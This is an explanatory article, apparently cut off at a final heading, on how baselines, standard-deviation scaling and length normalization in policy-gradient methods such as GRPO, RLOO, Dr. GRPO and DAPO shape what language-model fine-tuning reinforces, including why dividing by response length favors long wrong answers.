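# How reward normalization and baselines shape what policy-gradient fine-tuning reinforces

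## How a reward becomes a training update

Policy-gradient fine-tuning trains a language model on its own answers. A developer takes a model that already writes fluent text, samples several answers to a question, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards rather than from examples to copy. Developers use it to make assistants follow instructions and to train models to work through math and programming problems step by step.

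Before using a score in an update, training code subtracts a reference value from it. The code often then divides the result by the spread of scores among the answers to the same question, and often divides again by the length of the answer. Each operation changes how much the update raises or lowers the probability of a given answer, so it can change what the model learns even when the scores stay the same.

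### Policies, responses and rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the program running it draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

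Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. A response includes any reasoning the model writes before its final answer. For an agent, which is a model that acts through tools over many steps, a response is one whole attempt at a task.

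The reward $R(x,y)$ is a number that grades a response. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024) describes two ways of obtaining it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. For mathematics and code, a developer can instead use a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) uses about the simplest verifier possible, which gives a reward of 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward on a prompt is then the success rate $p$, the probability that the current policy answers that prompt correctly.

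### The policy gradient

Training seeks parameters that make the expected reward large. For one prompt the expected reward is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

The sum runs over every text the model could write, so no computer can evaluate it, and the same goes for its gradient, the list of derivatives that shows how $J$ changes with each parameter. Sampling offers a way around this. The identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns the gradient into an average over responses drawn from the policy:

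$$\nabla J=\sum_y R\,\nabla\pi_\theta=\sum_y \pi_\theta\,R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces this step, the log-derivative trick, to Williams's 1992 REINFORCE algorithm. In practice, a program samples a few responses, multiplies each reward by the gradient of that response's log-probability, and averages the products.

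The factor $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, called the score, is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. A small step in the opposite direction makes $y$ less likely. The reward sets the size of the step. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its score is a sum of one term per token, and in the simplest version every term has the same multiplier. Wang and colleagues call this multiplier the "gradient coefficient". Ordinary supervised training on example answers sets it to 1 for every token. Training only on the model's own correct answers sets it to 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. Baselines and normalization are other ways to set it.

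For example, suppose a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ gives the correct answer with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and a wrong answer otherwise. If $p=0.25$, the score is $1-p=0.75$ for the correct answer and $-p=-0.25$ for the wrong one. The correct answer comes up a quarter of the time and contributes $1\times0.75$, its reward times its score. The wrong answer has a reward of 0 and contributes nothing, so the average is $0.25\times0.75=0.1875$. This equals $p(1-p)$, the derivative of the success rate with respect to $\theta$, so a step along it raises $p$.

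### Subtracting a baseline

Suppose a reward model scores every response between 7 and 8. Each sampled response then has a large positive multiplier, so the update raises the probability of all of them, including the poor ones. Over many samples the excess cancels, because the update raises better responses more strongly. But the update from a single batch mostly reflects which responses happened to be sampled. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward removes much of this noise. The reward after baseline subtraction and any scaling is called the advantage, and its sign determines whether the update raises or lowers a response's probability.

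The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged. Its contribution to the average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]=b\sum_y\pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Moving $b$ outside the sum requires the baseline to be independent of the sampled response given the prompt, as Han and Hu (2026) state in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The baseline can depend on the prompt and on other responses to it, provided the program draws those responses independently. An update is unbiased if its average equals the true gradient.

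In the one-parameter example, a baseline of 0.25 makes the correct answer contribute $0.75\times0.75=0.5625$ and the wrong answer $(-0.25)\times(-0.25)=0.0625$. Their probability-weighted average is still 0.1875, but the variance of a single-sample estimate falls from 0.105 to 0.047. Other baselines can increase the variance. With $b=-1$, the average is still 0.1875 but the variance rises to 0.574. The best baseline is 0.75, three times the mean reward, because both answers then contribute exactly 0.1875 and the variance is zero.

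Han and Hu give the general formula. Writing $s$ for the score, the baseline with the least variance is

$$b^\star=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\lVert s\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s\rVert^2},$$

an average of rewards in which responses with large scores count for more. It coincides with the mean reward only if the reward and the squared size of the score are uncorrelated. Han and Hu doubt that this holds for language models, because the squared size grows with response length and length tends to go together with reward. The mean reward is a convenient baseline, then, and possibly far from the best one.

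Their note also describes how this guarantee can fail in practice. Large training systems often generate responses with separate software whose token probabilities differ slightly from those of the training software. Reweighting each response by the exact ratio of its two probabilities corrects for the mismatch. But developers commonly truncate these ratios to limit their size, and after truncation, adding a constant to every reward changes the average of the plain reward-weighted update.

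A baseline may do more than lower variance. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that gradient noise and the curvature of the objective do not alone determine how reinforcement learning proceeds. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) examines natural policy gradient, a method that rescales each update to suit the geometry of the policy's probabilities. The variance in that setting is unbounded with or without a baseline, yet training converges to the best policy when the baseline is the expected reward. In that analysis, the baseline mainly makes individual updates less aggressive. Both papers study settings simpler than a large language model, but they give reason to expect that two baselines can lead training along different paths even if they produce the same average update.

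### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The usual baseline is the policy's average reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, estimates it with a critic, another network that predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) objects that the critic requires a lot of memory and computation, because it is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. The paper instead proposes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and compares responses to the same prompt with one another.

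One training step runs as follows.

1. For each question, the program samples a group of $G$ responses from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used $G=64$.
2. It scores them, which gives rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Shao and colleagues took the scores from a learned reward model, whereas later work on reasoning often uses a verifier.
3. It subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar r$ from each reward and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards:

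$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

4. It assigns the advantage $A_i$ to every token of response $i$.
5. It averages the token terms within each response, then averages over the group, and moves the parameters along the result:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})$$

The full objective also penalizes drift from a fixed reference model, though Liu and colleagues, among others, omit this penalty when a verifier supplies the reward. When several updates reuse the same responses, each token's term also includes the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time in its RLHF experiments with PPO.

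GRPO thus makes three choices that a developer could make differently. It uses the group mean as its baseline. It applies standard-deviation scaling (the division in step 3), which gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. It also applies length normalization (the factor $1/|y_i|$), which weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong response. Liu and colleagues kept the group mean but dropped both divisions, and called their variant Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right".

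In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO training on about 144,000 questions raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. GRPO spread widely after DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) later proved in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that GRPO becomes equivalent, in the large-sample limit, to an ideal algorithm with access to the critic's true values, so using the group mean instead of training a critic loses little.

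### One group of eight

If two of the eight responses in a group are correct, with reward 1, and six are wrong, with reward 0, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviation from the mean is 0.5625 for each correct response and 0.0625 for each wrong one. The average over all eight responses is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on visual agents, lists the three common definitions of the advantage, which give the following values for this group.

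| Rule | Each correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with no baseline | +1 | 0 |
| Reward minus group mean (Dr. GRPO) | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation (GRPO) | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Reward minus mean of the other seven (RLOO) | +0.857 | −0.286 |

Without a baseline, only the two correct responses affect the update. With the group's mean reward as the baseline, the six wrong responses affect it too. Each has an advantage one third the size of a correct response's, with the opposite sign, so the advantages sum to zero. If all eight responses had received the same reward, the group would be a zero-variance group. Every centered reward would be zero, and the group would contribute nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

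The group mean includes the reward of the response being judged, which violates the independence condition in the baseline proof. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) avoids this by using the mean reward of the other responses. The idea is older than GRPO. It comes from *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019), which used it to train a sequence model that predicts solutions to the Travelling Salesman Problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Ahmadian and colleagues brought it to RLHF, treating the whole response as a single action, and reported better results than with PPO. In the worked group, a correct response has one correct response among the other seven, so its baseline is $1/7=0.143$ and its advantage is 0.857. A wrong response has two, so its baseline is $2/7=0.286$ and its advantage is −0.286.

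Each of these numbers is $8/7$ of the corresponding Dr. GRPO advantage. The factor is the same for any rewards whatever. If $S$ is the sum of all rewards in the group, then

$$R_i-\frac{S-R_i}{G-1}=\frac{G\,R_i-S}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\Big(R_i-\frac{S}{G}\Big).$$

The left-hand side is the leave-one-out advantage, and the bracket on the right is the reward minus the group mean. Including a response's own reward in its baseline therefore only shrinks the update. The reward raises the baseline by $1/G$ of its value, which cancels that share of the response's signal. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) and *Dr. Kernel* (2026), two papers on training agents and code-writing models, both derive that the average update is $(G-1)/G$ times the true gradient, which is 7/8 for a group of eight and 63/64 for the groups in *DeepSeekMath*. Han and Hu regard Dr. GRPO and RLOO as practically equivalent because a slightly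 larger learning rate (the size of the step that training takes along the gradient) makes up the difference. This holds as long as all groups have the same size.

Standard-deviation scaling removes even this difference. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that dividing leave-one-out advantages by their standard deviation cancels the factor $G/(G-1)$ and gives exactly the GRPO advantages. In the worked group, the leave-one-out advantages have a standard deviation of 0.495, so an advantage of 0.857 becomes $0.857/0.495=1.73$, the same value as in GRPO.

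The multiplier that separates GRPO from Dr. GRPO varies from question to question, so no single learning rate can compensate for it. It is $1/0.433=2.31$ here, but it would be 2 for a group with four correct responses, where the standard deviation is 0.5.

### Two meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" has two meanings in work on these methods. In statistics, an estimate is biased if its average differs from the quantity it estimates, here the gradient of expected reward. Researchers usually ignore a constant factor when they apply this definition to policy gradients, and by that convention both RLOO and the group mean without scaling are unbiased. "Bias" can also mean that training moves the policy toward some behavior, such as longer or more confident answers, that the developer did not set out to reward.

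Liu and colleagues attribute a "length bias" and a "difficulty bias" to GRPO, and both meanings of "bias" apply. Dividing by response length or by the group's standard deviation makes the average update differ from the gradient of expected reward by more than a constant factor, and it also shifts weight toward particular responses or questions.

A statistical error does not always tilt training toward any behavior. Using the group mean as the baseline biases the gradient estimate, making the average update an eighth too small in a group of eight. But this shrinks the update by the same proportion for every response, so it favors no behavior. Training can also tilt toward a behavior when the gradient estimate is unbiased. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to longer answers regardless of their quality. RLOO estimates the gradient of that reward without bias, but training on it will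 still make the answers longer. Correcting the estimator would not help, because the fault is in the reward.

Whether an estimate is statistically biased also depends on the chosen objective. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof by Davis and Recht that GRPO maximizes an arcsine transformation of the expected reward instead of the expected reward. The GRPO update is therefore a sensible estimate of the transformed objective's gradient, even though it is a biased estimate of the expected reward's gradient. Only experiments can show whether a policy trained on the transformed objective behaves worse, because the proof of bias doesn't establish this.

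## Dividing by response length and the growth of wrong answers

In January 2025 DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose answers grew steadily longer during training. DeepSeek had applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model (one that has only learned to continue text), without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper describes the growth in length as an increase in "thinking time" that fostered reflection and the search for alternative solutions. It also reports an "aha moment", when the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often in its reflections. Other groups reproduced the growth in length, and researchers often took longer answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason.

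Two months later, Liu and colleagues attributed part of the growth to GRPO's length normalization. This normalization weakens the penalty on long wrong answers, so a model could write longer and longer ones without getting better at mathematics.

### How the division favors long wrong answers

In the group of eight responses described earlier, GRPO gives each of the two correct responses an advantage of +1.73 and each of the six wrong ones −0.58. Suppose the correct responses have 200 and 800 tokens, and two of the wrong ones have 400 and 1,600. The table shows each token's weight, in thousandths, when the divisor is the response's own length and when it is 1,000 for every response.

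| Response | Advantage | Weight per token, divided by own length | Weight per token, divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | +1.73 | +8.66 | +1.73 |
| Correct, 800 tokens | +1.73 | +2.17 | +1.73 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.58 | −1.44 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, 1,600 tokens | −0.58 | −0.36 | −0.58 |

With length normalization, the short correct answer receives the strongest reinforcement per token and the long wrong answer the weakest penalty. The larger number of tokens in a long response does not make up for this. The score of a response is already a sum over its tokens, so its contribution is

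$$\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})=\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

This is the ordinary policy-gradient term with $A_i/|y_i|$ in place of $A_i$. The 1,600-token answer is therefore penalized only a quarter as much per token as the 400-token answer, although both received a reward of 0.

A small example shows where this leads. Let $q$ be the probability that a wrong answer has 1,600 tokens rather than 400, and let a single parameter control it through the same logistic formula as in the earlier one-parameter example. The score is $1-q$ for the long answer and $-q$ for the short one, so the average update from wrong answers is

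$$q(1-q)\left(\frac{A}{1600}-\frac{A}{400}\right).$$

For $A=-0.58$ this is positive, so training makes long wrong answers more common. The two terms should cancel because the two answers earn the same reward, and with a constant divisor they do. Among correct answers, $A$ is positive, so the update favors the short ones.

The effect on average length is harder to predict. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training sets push length upward because they produce more wrong responses. The number of wrong responses alone does not establish this. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so each wrong response carries less weight when wrong responses are common. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage of +2.65 balances the combined advantage of the seven wrong ones, at about −0.38 each. In the example with four lengths, if long and short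 versions are equally common among both correct and wrong answers, the pull toward short correct answers would be twice as strong as the pull toward long wrong ones.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise finds that correct and wrong responses contribute about equally in GRPO, and calls the effect of the length bias there "not very significant". It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that applies clipping to whole responses. This clipping leaves correct responses dominant, and answers become shorter. The mechanism's clearest prediction is therefore that the length gap between wrong and correct answers should widen.

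### The comparison with Dr. GRPO

To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues trained Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-1.5B once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. The questions came from the MATH training set, and a verifier gave each response a reward of 1 or 0. The prompts used DeepSeek's R1 template, an instruction to write the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags. During training, the researchers tested both models on five math benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

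Reward and response length rose together in both runs. After reward gains slowed, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the five test sets, Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy.

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model that starts much weaker at mathematics. Under GRPO, accuracy and response length again rose together, and Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length. They warn that someone who saw only the GRPO curves might have concluded that long reasoning also emerges in Llama models after extra pretraining on mathematics.

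Accuracy can also rise a great deal without very long answers. Dr. GRPO training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 43.3% in tests that capped answers at 3,000 tokens. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain is eight more correct answers.

These experiments leave open how much the length divisor matters. Dr. GRPO also drops standard-deviation scaling, so the comparison cannot show which of the two changes shortened the wrong answers. The models in the direct comparisons had at most 3 billion parameters. Responses also still grew under Dr. GRPO while reward was rising, so the divisor cannot account for all the growth.

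### The same divisor in PPO code

Liu and colleagues also read the loss code in five open-source implementations of PPO: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. The PPO objective sums over tokens without dividing by response length, but all five implementations divided by it, a practice that predates GRPO.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the division by response length came from pretraining code. That code packs text into blocks of a fixed length and averages the loss over each block, which helps numerical stability. Because all blocks are equally long, averaging only scales the loss by a constant. In reinforcement learning, responses vary in length, so the same averaging divides their losses by different numbers. The correction changes one line of code, replacing the response length with a constant such as the maximum number of tokens allowed.

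The audit weakened one argument for treating longer responses as a sign of reasoning. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero both reproduced R1-Zero's growth in response length using PPO, but their code divided by response length, as GRPO does. Their results are therefore weaker evidence than they had seemed that the growth did not depend on GRPO's formula.

### Changing only the divisor

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) later kept standard-deviation scaling and changed only the divisor. They compared GRPO's average within each response with DAPO's average over all tokens in the group, which gives every token the same divisor. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaging within each response left wrong answers much longer than correct ones. DRPO, another training method that divides by response length, produced a similarly large gap.

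GRPO's averaging also made training unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but not on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a larger reasoning model to write long solutions. Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference to how much response lengths vary, since the weights become more unequal as the lengths differ more. Among responses to the same prompt, the standard deviation of length was 1.10 times the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.45 times the mean for the distilled model.

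Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncWebRL*, studied the same problem in agents that operate websites from screenshots. Their divisor was the number of steps in an attempt. A step is one action, such as a click, plus the text the model writes for it. The project's documentation, in *Algorithm Design*, compares the division to giving each attempt one vote that is split among its tokens, so each token in a long attempt gets a smaller share. When training began, failed attempts averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1, largely because failing agents tended to continue until they reached the step limit. Dividing by the step count therefore reduced the weight of each token in a failed attempt by a factor of about 2.4, relative to a token in a successful one.

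Bai and colleagues divided by a constant of 10 instead of the step count. Two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model solved about as many test tasks with either divisor, but they took fewer steps with the constant. With the step count as divisor, the text at each step also grew about a third longer, mainly because the agents kept adding to a written memory that they carried between steps. These agents filled the memory with generic entries such as "current_step" and kept the same set of entries from start to finish in only 7% of attempts, compared with 65% under the constant.

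Two further tests support this explanation. Telling the model to compress its memory reduced the constant rewriting but did not remove it, and doubling the step limits made the memory grow faster. A third test fits less well. Bai and colleagues found milder memory growth under RAFT++, which uses the same divisor but trains only on successful attempts, and they took this as evidence that the divisor was to blame. But RAFT++ gives failed attempts no weight, so a weakened penalty on failures cannot explain the growth. Because the division also favors shorter attempts among the successful ones, something else probably contributed. The researchers ran each configuration only once, relying on earlier evidence that repeated runs on this benchmark end with similar success rates.

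*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with training on correct answers alone. Both methods were used to train Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers at first became shorter and then much longer, while correct answers grew only slightly. With training on correct answers alone, correct and wrong answers remained about equally long.

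This suggests that training on wrong answers drives the lengthening, but it does not isolate the effect of dividing by response length, because the comparison removed the wrong answers entirely. The model trained only on correct answers was also less accurate, at 53.6% compared with 71.4% for GRPO. Since wrong answers became rarer as GRPO training went on, those that remained may have come from harder puzzles.

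The effect can be small early in training. *R$^2$PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to a sample of 100 grade-school problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct ones stayed at 212. There is also little evidence that the divisor changes accuracy much. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct responses alone with training on wrong responses alone and found the same performance trends with GRPO and Dr. GRPO.

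### What R1-Zero's growing length showed

None of these experiments retrained R1-Zero, which is far larger than the models they used. Liu and colleagues did compare it with DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions. Correct answers had grown from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, and wrong answers from 1,039 to 8,206. Both were about eight times longer, so wrong answers were still about 1.7 times as long as correct ones. If length normalization had been the main cause of this growth, wrong answers should have grown by a larger factor than correct ones, because dividing by length favors short correct answers.

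The comparison is rough because R1-Zero solved most of the questions that the base model had answered wrongly, so the averages before and after training cover different questions. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that wrong answers are longer because hard questions require more reasoning and cause more errors.

It is also unclear whether DeepSeek's code divided by length when it trained R1-Zero. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* includes the divisor, but the one in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a single unit and has no such term. The code may not match the printed formula, as the PPO audit showed. A higher length limit more simply explains one sudden increase in length. At step 8,200 of 10,400, DeepSeek doubled the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and performance jumped.

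The "aha moment" is weaker evidence of a new ability than it first appeared. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. Self-reflection appeared more often in R1-Zero's responses, but it didn't reliably accompany higher accuracy. When they sampled 100 responses to each of a set of questions, responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than the others in nearly half of the comparisons.

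Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models that almost never used the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens in 17 of them. In the open model OLMo-3, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining whose data included written reasoning. Reinforcement learning later raised it to about 12.7. Kou and colleagues conclude that the word usually comes from training data, although some reinforcement-learning recipes make it more common.

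Longer reasoning can still be useful, but making a model write more does not by itself improve its answers. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), a direct reward for length made responses much longer while accuracy stayed roughly flat.

Nohara and colleagues trained models with length penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while a version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Beyond the peak, the model's most common answer to a question kept becoming more reliable, but its individual answers varied more around it. On AIME 2025, the hardest of their mathematics tests, the accuracy of the two Qwen3 models was still rising at the longest lengths tested.

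## Replacements for the length divisor and what each one favors

Dr. GRPO's constant is one of several replacements for GRPO's division by response length. All of them change the same factor. If $L_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, the update from one group is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i\,A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

GRPO uses $w_i=1/(G L_i)$, and Dr. GRPO uses $w_i=1/(GM)$ with a constant $M$. DAPO (Yu et al., 2025) averages over all the tokens in the group together. *VL Norm* (He, Luo et al., 2025), first circulated as *ΔL Normalization*, keeps a weight that depends on length but rescales it to reduce noise. *λ-GRPO* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) learns the weights during training. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026) averages over correct and wrong responses separately.

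### One group under six rules

Suppose that in the earlier group of eight, the two correct responses have 200 and 800 tokens, three wrong ones have 400 each, and the other three have 1,600 each, for a total of 7,000 tokens. The table gives the weight on each token in thousandths, on the same scale as the earlier table. Every row uses the advantages +1.73 and −0.58, so the rows differ only in how they treat length. Dr. GRPO itself would also drop the standard-deviation scaling. The last column divides the total weight on tokens in wrong responses by the total weight on tokens in correct ones, ignoring signs.

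| Rule | Correct, 200 | Correct, 800 | Wrong, 400 | Wrong, 1,600 | Wrong total ÷ correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own length (GRPO) | +8.66 | +2.17 | −1.44 | −0.36 | 1 |
| All tokens together (DAPO) | +1.98 | +1.98 | −0.66 | −0.66 | 2 |
| Constant of 1,000 (Dr. GRPO) | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 2 |
| ΔL normalization, α = 1 | +4.43 | +1.11 | −0.74 | −0.18 | 1 |
| λ-GRPO with λ = −1 | +2.25 | +1.97 | −0.72 | −0.57 | 1.8 |
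| Balanced aggregation | +3.46 | +3.46 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1 |

DAPO, the constant divisor, and balanced aggregation penalize every token in this group's wrong answers equally, regardless of the answer's length. Under ΔL normalization with α = 1, a token in a 1,600-token wrong answer receives a quarter of the penalty of a token in a 400-token one, the same ratio as in GRPO.

### Equal weight for every token

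DAPO sets $w_i=1/N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the group. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) explains that if every response has an equal share of the loss, each token in a long response has less influence, so the model learns less from long, complex solutions. Yu and colleagues were thus worried about long correct answers, but equal token weights also address Liu and colleagues' concern about long wrong ones.

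DAPO and Dr. GRPO are similar, but they weight questions differently. In the example, DAPO's rule amounts to a constant divisor of 875, the average response length in the group. For a question whose responses average 8,750 tokens, each token would get a tenth as much weight. Wang, Zhao and colleagues left Dr. GRPO out of their experiments because it differs from DAPO only by a factor common to the whole group, but that factor varies from question to question. As He and colleagues describe it, DAPO divides by the token count of the whole batch, which would treat all questions alike, though updates would still shrink as responses grow during training.

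Equal token weights also give long responses a larger share of the update. Huang and colleagues show that the total weight on correct responses is proportional to their average length, $\bar T_+$, and the total weight on wrong responses is proportional to their average length, $\bar T_-$. They call this "sign-length coupling". In the example, correct responses average 500 tokens and wrong responses average 1,000, so wrong responses receive twice the total weight.

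*Cliff* (2026) finds the same dependence on the two averages but treats it as harmless. By its analysis, GRPO encourages longer responses if and only if correct responses are longer than wrong ones, so training amplifies any relation between length and correctness already in the model's samples. This holds for rules that weight all tokens equally, but GRPO's division by length makes the two totals equal regardless of length.

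A result by Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, shows why the imbalance matters less than it seems to. Take one question with success rate $p$. Scores average to zero over all responses, so the average score is $\nabla p/p$ among correct responses and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ among wrong ones. If a rule gives every correct response the weight $w_+$ and every wrong one the weight $w_-$, the average update is

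$$p\,w_+(1-p)\,\frac{\nabla p}{p}+(1-p)\,w_-\,(-p)\left(-\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}\right)=\big[(1-p)\,w_++p\,w_-\big]\,\nabla p.$$

The bracket is positive, so the update points along the true gradient for that question whatever the two weights are. Doubling the weight on wrong responses, for example, lengthens the step without changing its direction. A difference in average length between correct and wrong answers therefore cannot by itself bias the average update on a question toward a behavior.

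It can still add noise, because in a single group the surplus weight on wrong responses acts like a poorly chosen baseline, whose effect cancels only over many samples. The cancellation also fails if training selects responses by length. *QLPO* (2026) describes this problem in GFPO, a method that trains only on the shortest responses in each pool. When the wrong responses in that selection contain more tokens than the correct ones, the update lowers the probability of short responses in general, and the model drifts toward longer ones. *QLPO* reports this drift in its own GFPO runs.

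### Separate averages for correct and wrong responses

Balanced aggregation equalizes the two totals without making every response count equally. It computes one average over all the tokens of correct responses and another over all the tokens of wrong ones, then weights each average by the number of responses behind it. With rewards of 0 and 1, this gives

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G\,\bar T_+}\ \text{ for correct responses},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{G\,\bar T_-}\ \text{ for wrong ones}.$$

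Some of the original length incentive remains because the averages come from the group itself. If a group has only one wrong response, $\bar T_-$ is that response's own length, so its weight is the same as in GRPO. Long wrong answers therefore still get a smaller penalty on questions the model nearly always solves, though this effect fades as wrong responses become more common. Likewise, short correct answers still get a bonus on questions the model rarely solves, and it fades as correct responses become more common.

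Huang and colleagues compared three rules inside DAPO, keeping its other features fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps, with 16 responses per question, on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. The table gives percentage accuracy at the last step, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

| Training set and model | Own length | All tokens together | Balanced |
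|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

Balanced aggregation had the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings, but it led by more than half a percentage point in only one. When runs were compared at their best steps, it led in two settings. Averaging all tokens together led to the largest drop in accuracy late in training. With that method, Qwen3-1.7B peaked at 48.4% on Polaris and ended at 43.5%.

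Huang and colleagues attribute the differences to response length. They expect averaging all tokens together to work best when lengths vary a lot but correct and wrong answers have similar average lengths, and dividing by each response's own length to work best when lengths vary less but the averages are further apart. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had more variable lengths and usually a smaller gap between the average lengths of correct and wrong answers. As predicted, it did better at its best step with all tokens averaged together, but at the last step on DAPO-17k the order was reversed.

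They also cite the training loss, which stayed near zero under balanced aggregation and GRPO's rule but well above zero when all tokens counted equally. This difference follows from the response lengths alone. On fresh samples, before any parameter changes, the loss is minus the weighted sum of the advantages. In the group of eight, it is 0.25 when all tokens are averaged together and 0 under the other two rules, whatever the model is learning. The accuracy figures are better evidence, but they favor balanced aggregation only modestly.

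### Noise from long responses

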